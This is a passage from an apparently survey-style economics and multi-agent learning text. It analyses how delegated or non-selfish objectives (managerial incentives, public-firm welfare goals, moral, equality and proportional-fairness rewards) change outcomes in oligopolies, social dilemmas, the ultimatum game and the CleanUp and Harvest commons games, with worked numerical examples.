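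But the other owner can do the same. In equilibrium both set λ at −0.8, each firm produces 36 units, the price falls to 28, and each firm earns 648. Neither owner would return to profit maximisation alone, because that firm would earn only 576. The owners face a prisoner's dilemma. Consumer surplus rises from 1,800 to 2,592, and total surplus from 3,600 to 3,888.

The incentive weakens as the number of firms grows. If the example is extended to more firms, the amount each owner wants its manager to add to what a unit earns falls from 18 with two firms to about 8 with ten and less than 2 with fifty. Fershtman and Judd prove that managers become profit maximisers as the number of firms approaches infinity. A monopolist's manager should also maximise profit, because there is no rival to influence.

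The result also depends on the form of the contract. An owner who knew demand exactly could order the manager to make 30 units. The rival could not change that output, so its best output would also be 30, and both would earn 900. Fershtman and Judd argue that such orders are unattractive when demand is uncertain, because the owner wants a manager who can react to the market. In *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, Fanti, Gori and Sodini let managers bargain with owners over the contract and find that both the sales incentives and the dilemma can disappear.

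*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) extends the argument to learning programs. Each firm's user enters the firm's unit cost into a program, which then sets its output in each round. The programs minimise regret, so in the long run each does about as well as the best fixed output would have done against its rival's actual outputs. In a market like ours, the programs' average outputs converge to the equilibrium. A user can do better by entering a cost below the true one, because its program then produces more and the rival's program learns to produce less.

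In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, two honest users earn 1/36 each. If only one lies, that user earns 1/32, and if both choose their lies optimally, each earns 1/50. These earnings are in the same proportions as 900, 1,012.5 and 648. Kolumbus and Nisan don't allow negative costs, so in our market both users would enter a cost of zero and earn about 778 each. They prove that honesty is an equilibrium in two-firm markets of this kind only if at least one firm produces nothing when both are honest, or if both firms' true costs are zero.

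Kolumbus and Nisan construct a two-by-two game in which both users do better by misreporting than by being honest. In another class of two-by-two games, where the players' interests are opposed, both users get exactly what they would have got by being honest.

### Prices instead of quantities

The direction reverses when firms choose prices. Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical products. Firm 1 sells 100 − 2p₁ + p₂ units, firm 2's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped, and each unit again costs 10. If both firms maximise profit, each charges 40 and earns 1,800.

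If firm 1 raises its price, firm 2's best response is to raise its own by a quarter as much. A firm therefore gains by charging more because its rival follows, whereas in the quantity market it gains by producing more because its rival then produces less. Firm 1's owner wants a manager who charges about 42.1. Firm 1 then earns 1,808, while firm 2, whose manager still maximises profit, earns 1,865. When both owners choose contracts of Fershtman and Judd's type, both firms charge about 42.7 and earn 1,874. The contracts now penalise sales, with λ at about 1.4. Both firms earn more because buyers pay higher prices. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, reached the same two results, with quantity competition moving closer to perfect competition and price competition closer to collusion.

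Altruism correspondingly costs a firm less profit here. The weight w that brings firm 1 its best price is about 0.26, so a firm gains from giving a little weight to its rival's profit, even if it is the only one to do so. Too much weight still reduces its profit. If only one firm maximises the sum of profits, it charges about 48.6 and earns 1,736, while its rival earns 2,066. The altruistic firm loses under 4% of its profit, compared with all of it in the quantity market.

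*The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001) qualifies the reversal. It shows that if owners can base the manager's objective on a combination of the firm's own profit and its rival's, the outcome is the same whether the managers set prices or quantities. In the example, both owners choose w = 1/3 when managers set prices and w = −1/5 when managers set quantities. Either way the price is 43.75 and each firm earns about 1,898. The owners still want altruism in the first case and spite in the second, but their choice of w offsets the difference between the two kinds of competition. Buyers therefore can't infer from a positive w that prices are higher than they would be with a negative one.

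### What the rival has to notice

A distorted objective helps a firm's owner only by changing what the rival does. In the quantity market, suppose firm 1's owner secretly tells its manager to make 45 units, while firm 2 still expects 30 and so makes 30. Firm 1 earns 675 instead of the 900 it would earn by making 30. If firm 2 never finds out, firm 1's owner does best with a manager who maximises profit.

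Bloomfield, in a doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago, tested this on executive pay. Under the theory, as Michael Katz refined it in 1991, firms in quantity competition gain from paying managers for revenue only if they credibly disclose the pay packages. When a new rule forced public firms to disclose executive pay in detail, large firms in quantity competition adopted revenue-based pay, but smaller firms and firms in price competition did not. Bloomfield found no evidence that the ordinary problems of motivating managers could explain the pattern.

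Learning programs may need less disclosure than managers do. Kolumbus and Nisan's programs observe only each other's past outputs, which is enough for the rival to adapt. Fershtman and Judd likewise expect managers to work out each other's incentives through repeated play. An owner who announces one objective but trains on another gains nothing from the announcement against a rival that learns from outputs. The objective must also stay fixed for long enough, because retraining the program every few rounds gives the rival nothing stable to adapt to.

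### Which objectives survive selection

Competition does not necessarily remove firms that aim at something other than profit, whether or not their owners chose that aim deliberately. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) models players who act on a distorted version of their payoffs, such as one with altruism, spite or overconfidence added, but whose success depends on their true payoffs. Types that earn more become more common, through imitation or because they take a larger share of the business. In almost every game of a broad class, the population never settles on pure payoff maximisation.

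A small distortion in a firm's view of its profit directly loses it little, and the rival's response can gain it more. Suppose firm 1 in the quantity market believes that each unit earns 3 more than it does. In equilibrium it produces 32 units and firm 2 produces 29. If firm 2 had stayed at 30, firm 1's profit would have fallen only from 900 to 896, because an output slightly off the best one is nearly as good. Firm 2's cut in output adds 32, which brings firm 1's profit to 928. With a distortion a tenth as large, the direct loss shrinks to about a hundredth, but the gain from the rival's response shrinks only to about a tenth. Some small distortion, in one direction or the other, therefore nearly always raises profit. Heifetz and colleagues point out that the same must be true of hiring a delegate with different preferences.

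Selection can favour an objective that raises a firm's profit while the objective is rare but lowers every firm's profit once it is common. One of their examples has the form of a market for two similar products, with players who overrate or underrate the return on their own output. The population converges on overconfidence. As the products become identical, the overestimate approaches 18 per unit in our market, the same distortion that Fershtman and Judd's owners choose. Each firm then earns 648.

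The theorem covers games in which players can vary their actions by small amounts, as with prices and quantities, but not games with a short list of moves. It also assumes that players know each other's objectives. Heifetz and colleagues find that noisy information about objectives is enough in their example, but they cite several models in which payoff maximisation is stable when nobody can observe anyone's objective.

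Which outcomes are stable also depends on the range of possible objectives. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* cites a 2007 result by Dekel and colleagues. If every conceivable objective can arise, only efficient outcomes are stable, because newcomers who recognise each other can cooperate among themselves and behave like everyone else towards the rest. The outcome in which each firm earns 648 would not last in such a population. But "efficient" here means efficient for the players. For two firms, that would be the cartel outcome, in which each earns 1,012.5 and buyers pay 55.

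### A public firm among private ones

Governments have long run a version of the experiment in which only one agent changes its objective. A state-owned firm may aim at total surplus while competing with private firms that aim at profit, which economists call a mixed oligopoly. In our market, the public firm makes 90 units, the price falls to cost, and the private firm leaves. Poyago-Theotoky (2024), in *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises*, explains that this happens whenever all firms have the same constant unit cost, and calls the result unsatisfactory because no mixed market remains to study.

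In *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly* (1989), De Fraja and Delbono assumed that each additional unit costs more to produce than the last. They found that when there are enough private firms, a public firm achieves higher welfare by maximising its own profit than by trying to maximise welfare directly. In an earlier version, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Welfare Maximizing Oligopolist* (1986), they called this result "rather paradoxical".

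Let the price again be 100 minus total output, and let q units cost q²/2 to produce, so that one more unit costs roughly q. Fixed costs are the same under both objectives, so they can be left out.

| Private firms | Total surplus if the public firm maximises total surplus | Total surplus if it maximises profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3,200 | 3,125 |
| 2 | 3,611 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 3,878 | 3,889 |
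| 10 | 4,541 | 4,556 |

With three private firms, the public firm makes 28.6 units and each private firm 14.3. The public firm's last unit costs 28.6 to make, while a private firm could have made it for about half that. If the public firm maximises profit instead, all four make 16.7. Total output falls, so buyers and firms together lose 147 in value, but production costs fall by 159. The more private firms there are, the closer the price already is to cost, so the public firm has less underproduction to correct. This argument depends on rising costs, because otherwise it would not matter which firm made the last unit.

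However, total surplus does not show who gains. With three private firms, consumer surplus is 2,551 when the public firm pursues total surplus and 2,222 when it pursues profit, even though total surplus is slightly lower under the first objective. The private firms bear most of the loss, earning 306 each instead of 417.

Later economists have questioned the conclusion in several ways, starting with the assumption that all firms decide at the same time. If the public firm can commit to its output first, it can't do worse than a profit maximiser, because it can always choose 16.7 and get the same result. In the example, its best choice is about 21.9, which yields a total surplus of 3,906. Capuano and De Feo (2009) criticise the policy advice in this literature for relying too heavily on the assumed order of moves, and let the firms in their model choose when to act.

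A public firm that can't move first can get the same result with a mixed objective, as Fershtman and Judd's owners do. In the example, the firm makes 21.9 units when it puts a weight of 4/7 on total surplus and 3/7 on its own profit, and the result is better than with either pure objective. Toshihiro Matsumura studied such mixtures in 1998 as a model of partly privatised firms. Poyago-Theotoky reports that he found full privatisation is never the best choice in his two-firm model, and full state ownership is best only if the public firm has a monopoly. He and Osamu Kanda showed in 2005 that pure welfare maximisation becomes optimal again when domestic private firms can enter the market freely.

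Poyago-Theotoky also describes a 1996 result by the economist Mark White, in which a subsidy makes the public firm's objective irrelevant. In the example with three private firms, a subsidy of 20 per unit leads every profit maximiser to make 20 units, the efficient amount. A public firm that maximises total surplus also makes 20, because it treats the subsidy as a transfer. Total surplus is 4,000 whether the public firm maximises profit or total surplus, which is higher than under any objective without the subsidy.

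## Two-player dilemmas with a moral or equality reward

A player in a prisoner's dilemma has only two moves, so it is easier to see what a new objective changes than it is with firms, which can adjust a price or an output by small amounts. Suppose two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 2 each, and a lone defector earns 4 while the cooperator earns 1. Selfish players both defect. The game affects nobody else, so total surplus is the sum of the two payoffs.

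### Equal but low payoffs

Now let both players train on an equality reward instead of their payoffs:

1 − |x₁ − x₂| / (x₁ + x₂).

For two players, this equality reward is 1 minus twice the Gini coefficient. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both score 1, while a lone defection scores 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Both equal outcomes are therefore equilibria, as with Jain's index, and the players have no reason to prefer mutual cooperation, which pays 3 each, to mutual defection, which pays 2 each.

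The equality reward protects a player that adopts it alone. A selfish rival defects, the equality player also defects, and both earn 2, as they did before. A player that maximises the sum of payoffs would cooperate with the defector and earn only 1.

### Moral learners against selfish ones

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) trained agents on both of these rewards and on three others inspired by moral philosophy. Each moral reward fully replaced the payoff. A learner kept a table of estimates of how much each move was worth, given both players' previous moves. It moved at random at first, then less and less often, until after 10,000 rounds it always chose the move with the highest estimate. Tennant and colleagues ran each pairing 100 times. The last two columns below show what a learner earns per round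 if both players keep to their final moves.

| Learner | Training reward in each round | Payoff against a selfish learner | Payoff against its own kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish | Own payoff | 2 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | Sum of both payoffs | 1 | 3 |
| Rule-based | −5 for defecting if the other player cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Kind | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | 1 | 3 |
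| Equality | The equality reward | 2 | 2 in half of the runs |
| Mixed | Half equality, half kindness, both on a scale from 0 to 1 | 1 | 3 |

The utilitarian, rule-based, kind and mixed learners cooperated with one another in every run, and selfish learners exploited them in every run. If one of two selfish players switched to any of these four rewards, its payoff would halve and its rival's would double.

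The rule-based learner could have defended itself without breaking its rule, since it is not penalized for defecting against a defector. But it isn't rewarded for doing so either, and its own losses don't affect its reward, so it has no incentive to stop cooperating.

Giving equality half the weight in the mixed reward did not make the learner more defensive. Against a defector, the learner scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7 for cooperating and only 0.5 for defecting. With these rewards, defecting scores higher only if equality's weight exceeds 0.625. Tennant and colleagues likewise found that the learner became more defensive only when equality had a very high weight, and that it then also cooperated less.

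Learners trained on equality alone exploited the cooperative learners in 15–20% of runs, although exploitation earned them a reward of 0.4 and mutual cooperation earned 1. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to unfinished learning, because with more rounds the equality learners slowly came to cooperate with these partners. In the original runs, the equality learners produced less equal payoffs than the utilitarian, rule-based and kind learners did. More training would not obviously help two equality learners that both defect, because they already receive the highest possible reward.

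### When the selfish outcome is less bad

Tennant and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other games. In the volunteer's dilemma, a lone defector earns 5 and the cooperator 2, so a selfish player prefers to cooperate if the other defects. In the stag hunt, a lone defector earns 4 and the cooperator 1, but each player earns 5 if both cooperate, so a selfish player prefers to cooperate if the other does.

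| Game | Payoff of each if both cooperate | Payoff of each if both defect | Runs in which two selfish learners both defect | Runs in which two equality learners both defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 4 | 1 | at most 25% | 40% |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 2 | 36% | 48% |

The equality reward reduced mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma but increased it in the volunteer's dilemma. When both players defect in the volunteer's dilemma, a selfish player can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by cooperating. The equality reward removes that incentive because it scores payoffs of 1 and 1 higher than payoffs of 2 and 5. Mutual defection did not fall in the stag hunt either, but the difference there is small enough to be chance, given 100 runs per pairing.

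Selfish learners also treated cooperative partners better in these games, exploiting them in 56–57% of runs in the volunteer's dilemma and at most 43% in the stag hunt. But exploiting a cooperative partner in the stag hunt is a mistake even for a selfish player, which earns 4 instead of the 5 it would get by cooperating. One cause may be the random play at the start of training. Against an opponent that moves at random, both moves earn an average of 3 in either game, so a selfish learner finds out little in the early rounds about which is better. These percentages may therefore depend on the training schedule as well as the rewards.

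### Selfish learners in mixed populations

An agent in a larger group can choose its partners and develop a reputation. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, studied groups of 16 with nine types of agent: selfish, utilitarian, rule-based, kind and equality agents, and four antisocial types with opposite goals, such as minimising the total payoff. Each group had eight agents of one type and one of each other type. In every episode, each agent saw everyone's last move, chose a partner and played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

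Selfish agents mostly defected in most groups, but cooperated nearly 40% of the time when equality agents were in the majority. They also cooperated more than usual when utilitarian agents were in the majority, but this fell to 10% by the second half of training. A utilitarian agent gains reward by cooperating even with a defector, so a selfish agent can exploit it without provoking a response. An equality agent scores 1 when it matches a partner's defection and 0 when the partner exploits it.

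Tennant and colleagues infer that the selfish agents learned to cooperate because the equality agents cooperated about 40% of the time, but this can't be the whole explanation. Against a partner that cooperates 40% of the time regardless of what the agent does, a selfish agent gets an average reward of 1.2 by cooperating and 2.2 by defecting. Cooperating benefits a selfish agent only if it affects how others treat the agent later, either because they respond to its last move or because they choose it as a partner more often.

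The group that moved selfish agents furthest towards cooperation was not the most cooperative overall. About 70% of all agents cooperated under a utilitarian or kind majority, compared with about 60% under a rule-based majority and fewer under an equality majority. Under the equality majority, equal payoffs came as often from mutual defection as from mutual cooperation.

The moral agents generally earned less than the selfish and antisocial ones, and the rule-based agents earned the least. A rule-based agent loses reward only if it defects against a partner that cooperated last time, so the rule-based agents learned to avoid any risk of this by choosing partners that had defected. Those partners then exploited them repeatedly, so following the rule helped the most aggressive agents earn high payoffs.

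### A threshold for cooperation

The moral rewards above mostly leave a player either open to exploitation or indifferent between good and bad equal outcomes. A mixed objective based on proportional fairness might avoid both problems. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, give each player the training reward

log(own payoff) + w × log(other's payoff),

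where w is the altruism weight. At w = 1, both players maximise the product of the payoffs.

Call the payoffs T for a lone defector (the temptation), R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for a lone cooperator. If the other player cooperates, cooperating brings a reward of (1 + w) log R and defecting brings log T + w log S. Cooperation is at least as good if

(1 + w) log R ≥ log T + w log S,

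which rearranges to

w ≥ log(T/R) / log(R/S).

With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is log(4/3)/log 3, or about 0.26. If the players add payoffs without logarithms, the condition is w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which gives a threshold of 0.5. Logarithms lower the threshold because they make the victim's loss, from 3 to 1, larger relative to the defector's gain, from 3 to 4.

With logarithms, adding a constant to every payoff also changes the threshold. If each player already has 10 and the formula includes this money, the payoffs become 14, 13, 12 and 11, and the threshold rises to 0.44. Without logarithms, it stays at 0.5. Xu and colleagues' general definition subtracts the lowest possible payoff before taking logarithms, but their theorem does not. Subtracting it here would turn the exploited player's payoff into 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Any positive w would then make mutual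 cooperation an equilibrium.

### The bad equilibrium remains

The theorem shows when mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but it does not show whether mutual defection has stopped being one. If the other player defects, defecting brings a reward of (1 + w) log P and cooperating brings log S + w log T. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium as long as

w ≤ log(P/S) / log(T/P).

Here both logarithms equal log 2, so the limit is 1. Without logarithms, the limit is (P − S)/(T − P), or 0.5.

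| | Payoffs added directly | Logarithms added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium | w ≥ 0.5 | w ≥ 0.26 |
| Mutual defection is an equilibrium | w ≤ 0.5 | w ≤ 1 |
| Cooperating is better against a player that moves at random | w > 0.5 | w > 0.55 |

Logarithms thus make cooperation possible at a lower weight, but they also make mutual defection harder to leave. This matters for learning programs, which usually start by moving roughly at random. At w = 0.4, two players that already cooperate have no reason to stop. But a player whose opponent moves at random gets more reward from defecting, and once both defect, neither gains by changing alone. The last row of the table suggests that learners that start at random need slightly more altruism with logarithms than without them.

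*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) adds a share of total payoff to each player's own payoff, without taking logarithms. It distinguishes the smallest share at which some equilibrium maximises total payoff from the smallest share at which every equilibrium does. Xu and colleagues find the first threshold for logarithmic payoffs, but a designer who cannot choose which equilibrium the learners reach needs the second.

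With slightly different payoffs, even w = 1 may not be enough. If mutual defection pays each player 2.2 instead of 2, its product is 4.84, while a lone defection still gives 4 × 1 = 4. Two players that maximise the product can then remain at mutual defection, even though they share the same objective and cooperating would give a product of 9. Players that maximise the sum would leave mutual defection, because one player switching to cooperation raises the sum from 4.4 to 5.

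The sum does not always prevent this either, particularly when only some players adopt it. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024) considers populations in which only some players are altruists. In some prisoner's dilemmas, universal defection remains an equilibrium, even for the altruists, as long as their share is below a threshold. For altruists who care about the total, this can happen only if two defectors together earn at least as much as a defector and a cooperator. The example does not meet this condition, because two defectors earn 4 together, while a defector and a cooperator earn 5.

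However, the property that keeps mutual defection stable also protects a player that is the only one to adopt the logarithmic objective. With w between 0.26 and 1, this player cooperates with a cooperator and defects against a defector, so it still earns 2 against a selfish rival. If it added payoffs directly with w above 0.5, it would cooperate and earn 1. Unlike an equality player, the logarithmic player gets more reward from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection, but it cannot bring about mutual cooperation alone.

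Logarithms have a clearer advantage in the volunteer's dilemma. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at a w of about 0.32, compared with 0.5 without logarithms, and mutual defection is not an equilibrium at any positive weight. How much the objective helps therefore depends on the game, and these calculations do not establish what happens in longer games, such as the simulated river-cleaning task that Xu and colleagues also study.

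### Fairness and money in the ultimatum game

A mixed objective can also include equality as a separate goal alongside the player's own payoff. Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested this with the ultimatum game in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*. In this game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of 1. If the responder accepts, they divide the sum as proposed, and if it refuses, both get nothing. In the simulation, the proposer offers 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and the responder simultaneously sets one of these amounts as the minimum it will accept.

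Each player keeps two tables of estimates, one for its payoff and one for a fairness reward, which it receives whenever the two players' payoffs are equal. It chooses the move with the highest weighted average of the two estimates. The fairness weight runs from 0, where only the payoff counts, to 1, where only fairness counts.

With a fairness weight of 0, both players chose 0.5 about 85% of the time and otherwise mostly settled on 0.3, so the proposer's payoff averaged about 0.53 and the responder's about 0.47. As the weight rose, the proposer began to offer 0.5 almost always, which lowered its own payoff and raised the responder's to about 0.5 each.

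Zhang and colleagues found that the responder's most common minimum demand was 0.5 at a low fairness weight, 0.3 at a medium weight, and 0.5 again at a high weight. They describe the responder at a medium weight as forgiving, because it would accept an occasional low offer.

A one-round calculation explains much of this reversal. Suppose the fairness reward is 0.2, as in the detailed simulations, and the proposer offers 0.3. If the responder accepts, it gets a payoff of 0.3 but no fairness reward. If it refuses, both players get a payoff of 0, which counts as equal, so the responder receives the fairness reward of 0.2.

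| Fairness weight | Weighted reward for accepting 0.3 | Weighted reward for refusing | Responder's more common minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.5 |

At a weight of 0.2, the responder would do better to accept a single low offer. However, a proposer with such a low weight tends to offer 0.3 after seeing the responder set a low minimum, so the responder has reason to demand 0.5 to keep future offers high.

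At 0.5, the proposer offers half even when the responder would accept less. The responder no longer needs a high minimum to get a fair offer, and with a low minimum it avoids losing 0.3 when the proposer makes a low offer by accident. These accidents continue throughout the simulation because each player still makes a random move 1% of the time.

At a weight of 0.8, the responder gets more reward from refusing a low offer than from accepting it, so it goes back to demanding half. In this calculation the switch happens at a weight of 0.6, and a larger fairness reward would make it happen at a lower weight. Zhang and colleagues also found that behaviour changed at lower weights when the fairness reward was larger.

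The return to a high minimum thus depends on counting two payoffs of zero as fair. At a weight of 1, all three minimums earn the responder the same reward, because it receives the fairness reward whether it accepts half or refuses it. Zhang and colleagues report that it chose each about equally often. When its minimum is 0.8, it refuses the proposer's offer of 0.5, so both players get nothing in about a third of rounds. Their average payoffs fall from 0.5 to about 0.33, even though fairness by this measure is perfect.

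The exact weights at which behaviour changes may also depend on how Zhang and colleagues update the payoff and fairness tables. For the payoff table, they assume that the player will later choose the move with the highest payoff, and for the fairness table, the move with the highest fairness value. The player actually chooses by the weighted average, so both tables can overestimate what it will receive.

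Zhang and colleagues also tested a version in which only the responder was rewarded for fairness. The proposer maximised its payoff and could see only its own previous offer. When the responder's fairness weight and fairness reward were low, the players settled on 0.3 for the responder and 0.7 for the proposer. When they were high enough, the players settled on 0.5 each. As with Fershtman and Judd's managers, the fairness objective raised the responder's payoff by changing its rival's behaviour. If the responder gets more reward from refusing 0.3 than from accepting it, the proposer gets nothing unless it offers more.

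## Harvesting and cleaning in simulated commons

Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma takes a single move, but in a commons a player spends hundreds of steps walking, gathering and sometimes working for others, and the results of its choices can come much later. Researchers study this with two small video games, CleanUp and Harvest, in which several learners move around a grid and collect apples worth 1 each. Nobody outside the group buys or owns the apples, so total surplus is the sum of the players' payoffs.

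### The two games

In CleanUp, apples grow in an orchard on one side of the map, and waste builds up in a river on the other. Apples grow more slowly as the waste increases, and above a certain level they stop growing. Players can remove waste, but they have to leave the orchard to do it, and they get no reward for cleaning. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) start each episode with the waste just above this level, so no apples grow until somebody cleans.

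Suppose that when one of five players cleans, all five get 2 more apples, but the cleaner could have picked 3 apples in the same time. The group gains 10 apples and loses 3, but the cleaner gets 2 instead of 3. If all five players reason selfishly, they all wait in the orchard and get nothing.

In Harvest, an apple grows back faster when there are more unpicked apples nearby, and a patch that the players strip bare never recovers. The group does best if everyone leaves some apples on each patch, but players can take the apples that others leave.

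In both games, players can also fine each other. Usually the target loses 50 and the player that imposes the fine loses 1 (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022, *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*).

To check that these games are social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues made some players defect in CleanUp by removing their ability to clean, and made some cooperate in Harvest by stopping them from picking in sparse patches. The resulting payoffs had the structure of a social dilemma. The study's ordinary selfish learners failed to find a good outcome in either game.

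Bad incentives only partly explain why players don't clean. Picking an apple brings an immediate reward, while the benefit of cleaning arrives later and depends on what everyone else does in the meantime. As a result, even a player that would gain from cleaning may not learn to do it.

### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues kept the payoff in the training reward and added two penalties, which they took from an economic model of human behaviour. In a one-round game with n players, player i receives

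xᵢ − e/(n − 1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − g/(n − 1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where the sums run over the other players j. The weight e sets the penalty for earning less than others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, and g sets the penalty for earning more, which they compare to guilt. They got their best results with e at 5 and g at 0.05.

In a long game, two players rarely pick an apple at the same step, so comparing their payoffs step by step would show inequality almost everywhere. The penalties are therefore based on running totals, which shrink by a fixed factor at each step before the newest payoff is added. The xᵢ at the front of the formula is still the current step's payoff.

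The running totals increase the effect of the small guilt weight. If the factor is 0.95, an apple adds 1 to the total at first, then 0.95, then about 0.90, and so on, for a sum of 20. When a player picks an apple while the others get none, the guilt penalty over time is 0.05 × 20 = 1, which cancels the value of the apple.

Envy can make fining others worthwhile. Suppose one player's running total is 10 and the other four are at 0. Each of the four loses 5/4 × 10 = 12.5 per step to envy. If one of them fines the leader, it no longer envies the leader, but it loses 1 and falls 1 behind the other three, so it loses another 3.75 to envy. Its loss at that step is 4.75 instead of 12.5, so its training reward rises even though its payoff falls.

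Hughes and colleagues tested the two penalties separately, with five players:

| | CleanUp | Harvest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guilt | More cooperation | Small improvement when all five players had it |
| Envy | No more cooperation than among selfish learners | Much larger improvement, even when only one player had it |

Guilt restrains only the players that have it, so it works only if enough players do. An envious player can restrain others by fining them, which is why one envious player was enough in Harvest. Fines are probably less useful in CleanUp because they can discourage picking apples but don't clean the river.

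Hughes and colleagues argue that both penalties help mainly through their timing. A player that takes more than its share receives a penalty immediately, long before the orchard fails, so it doesn't have to predict the long-term consequences of its actions. They supported this with runs in which the penalties arrived late.

The lone envious player is a rare case of one adopter improving the result for a whole group. The reported measures for Harvest are the group's total return, the apples consumed and how long the apples lasted, none of which measures how the envious player itself fared. It loses reward each time it fines another player, while all five players benefit from the surviving apples, so it could easily earn less than the players it fines.

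The penalties also share a weakness with the equality reward in two-player games. If the river is so dirty that nobody has any apples, all payoffs are 0 and so are both penalties. The players then have no reason to start cleaning beyond the apples they might get themselves.

### One objective for seven players

Xu and colleagues, who derived the threshold for cooperation in two-player dilemmas, also trained seven players in CleanUp. In their main comparison, w is 1, so all seven maximise the same objective. That objective is either the utilitarian sum of their expected payoffs or proportional fairness, the sum of the logarithms of those payoffs.

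| Common objective | Apples per episode at the end of training | Distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian sum | About 40 | Gini near 0.8; only two players harvest |
| Proportional fairness | About 120 | Similar amounts for all seven |

With the utilitarian sum, the other five players cleaned the river or did nothing.

Strangely, players trained to maximise the total end up with a third of the total that others achieve. Their objective favours the better outcome, since 120 apples score higher than 40, but they did not learn how to reach it.

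The rounded figures also allow a rough estimate of individual payoffs. With seven players, the Gini coefficient is 0.71 if two share everything equally and 0.86 if one has everything. A value of 0.8 with only two harvesters means one of them took about four fifths of the apples, or 32 out of 40. With proportional fairness, each player picked about 17. The group's total was about three times as high as under the utilitarian sum, but the top harvester under the utilitarian sum got about twice as many apples as anyone did under proportional fairness.

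### Credit under a common reward

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to credit assignment. The auction algorithm DRACO2 used attention to spread a delayed signal over earlier steps, but here the main difficulty is separating one player's contribution from those of six others.

Each player adjusts its policy according to an advantage, the amount by which an action's result exceeds what the player expected. With the utilitarian sum, every player learns from the same signal, the total of all seven players' advantages. If one player stands idle while another finds several apples, both receive the same positive signal, so the idle player learns to stand idle more often.

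With proportional fairness, the algorithm first divides each player's advantage by that player's expected payoff over the whole episode, because the index contains a logarithm. Suppose player A expects 2 apples and player B expects 30. If A then does better than expected by 1 apple and B by 3, the division gives 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B.

| | From A | From B | Common signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
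| Utilitarian sum | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Proportional fairness | 1/2 = 0.5 | 3/30 = 0.1 | 0.6 |

A can learn more easily from its own actions with proportional fairness than with the utilitarian sum, because only a sixth of the signal it receives comes from B's apples, rather than three quarters.

But this explanation works only for the poorer player. B receives the same signal of 0.6, and five sixths of it now comes from A. The division makes learning noisier for players that already earn a lot. Once all players expect the same payoff, the division no longer changes their relative weights. It should therefore help most early in training, when some players have not yet learned to harvest. Xu and colleagues similarly suggest that the fair objective encourages players to explore further whenever an imbalance arises.

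A designer can also reduce the noise by lowering w. Xu and colleagues tried several weights with proportional fairness and got the most apples at 0.7. The harvest was smallest at 1, the weight used in the comparison above, and it also fell when w was as low as 0.2. The Gini coefficient stayed between about 0.05 and 0.2 throughout.

A calculation shows why an intermediate weight can be best. Suppose cleaning gives each of seven players one more apple, but the cleaner could have picked three apples that will now go to waste. For simplicity, payoffs are added without logarithms, and luck affects each player's payoff equally and independently.

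| w | Reward for cleaning | Reward for picking | Share of the random variation that comes from the player's own payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 40% |
| 0.7 | 5.2 | 3 | 25% |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 14% |

At a weight of 0.2, a player still prefers picking to cleaning. At a weight of 1, cleaning has its greatest advantage, but 86% of the random variation in the signal comes from the other six players. The best weight has to be high enough to make cleaning worthwhile, but not so high that this variation obscures the effects of the player's own actions.

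Xu and colleagues did not test their explanation directly. They compared the utilitarian sum with proportional fairness only at w = 1, so the utilitarian sum might have done as well at w = 0.7. They also gave no figures for how players fare at w = 0, so it is unclear how much anyone gained over ordinary selfish training.

The setting was also fairly easy. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that apples grew back too quickly for seven players to create real scarcity, and they limited episodes to 100 steps to study how much a player's starting position matters. They have no proof that learning converges. Their best results come from Fair MAPPO, which inserts the fair advantage into a standard algorithm, but they do not show that the algorithm's theoretical guarantees still hold. A second algorithm was much less stable and did best at w = 0.5.

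### A better learner for the utilitarian sum

If the utilitarian players failed only because they learned badly, a better algorithm should help them. *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two trust-region methods, which limit how far a policy can change in one update. The players update one after another in random order, and each takes the earlier players' changes into account.

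Each player maximises the same α-fair index of all players' expected payoffs instead of its own payoff. The experiments used α values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and compared the results with those of the same methods trained on the utilitarian sum. They also included Fair MAPPO with w at 1.

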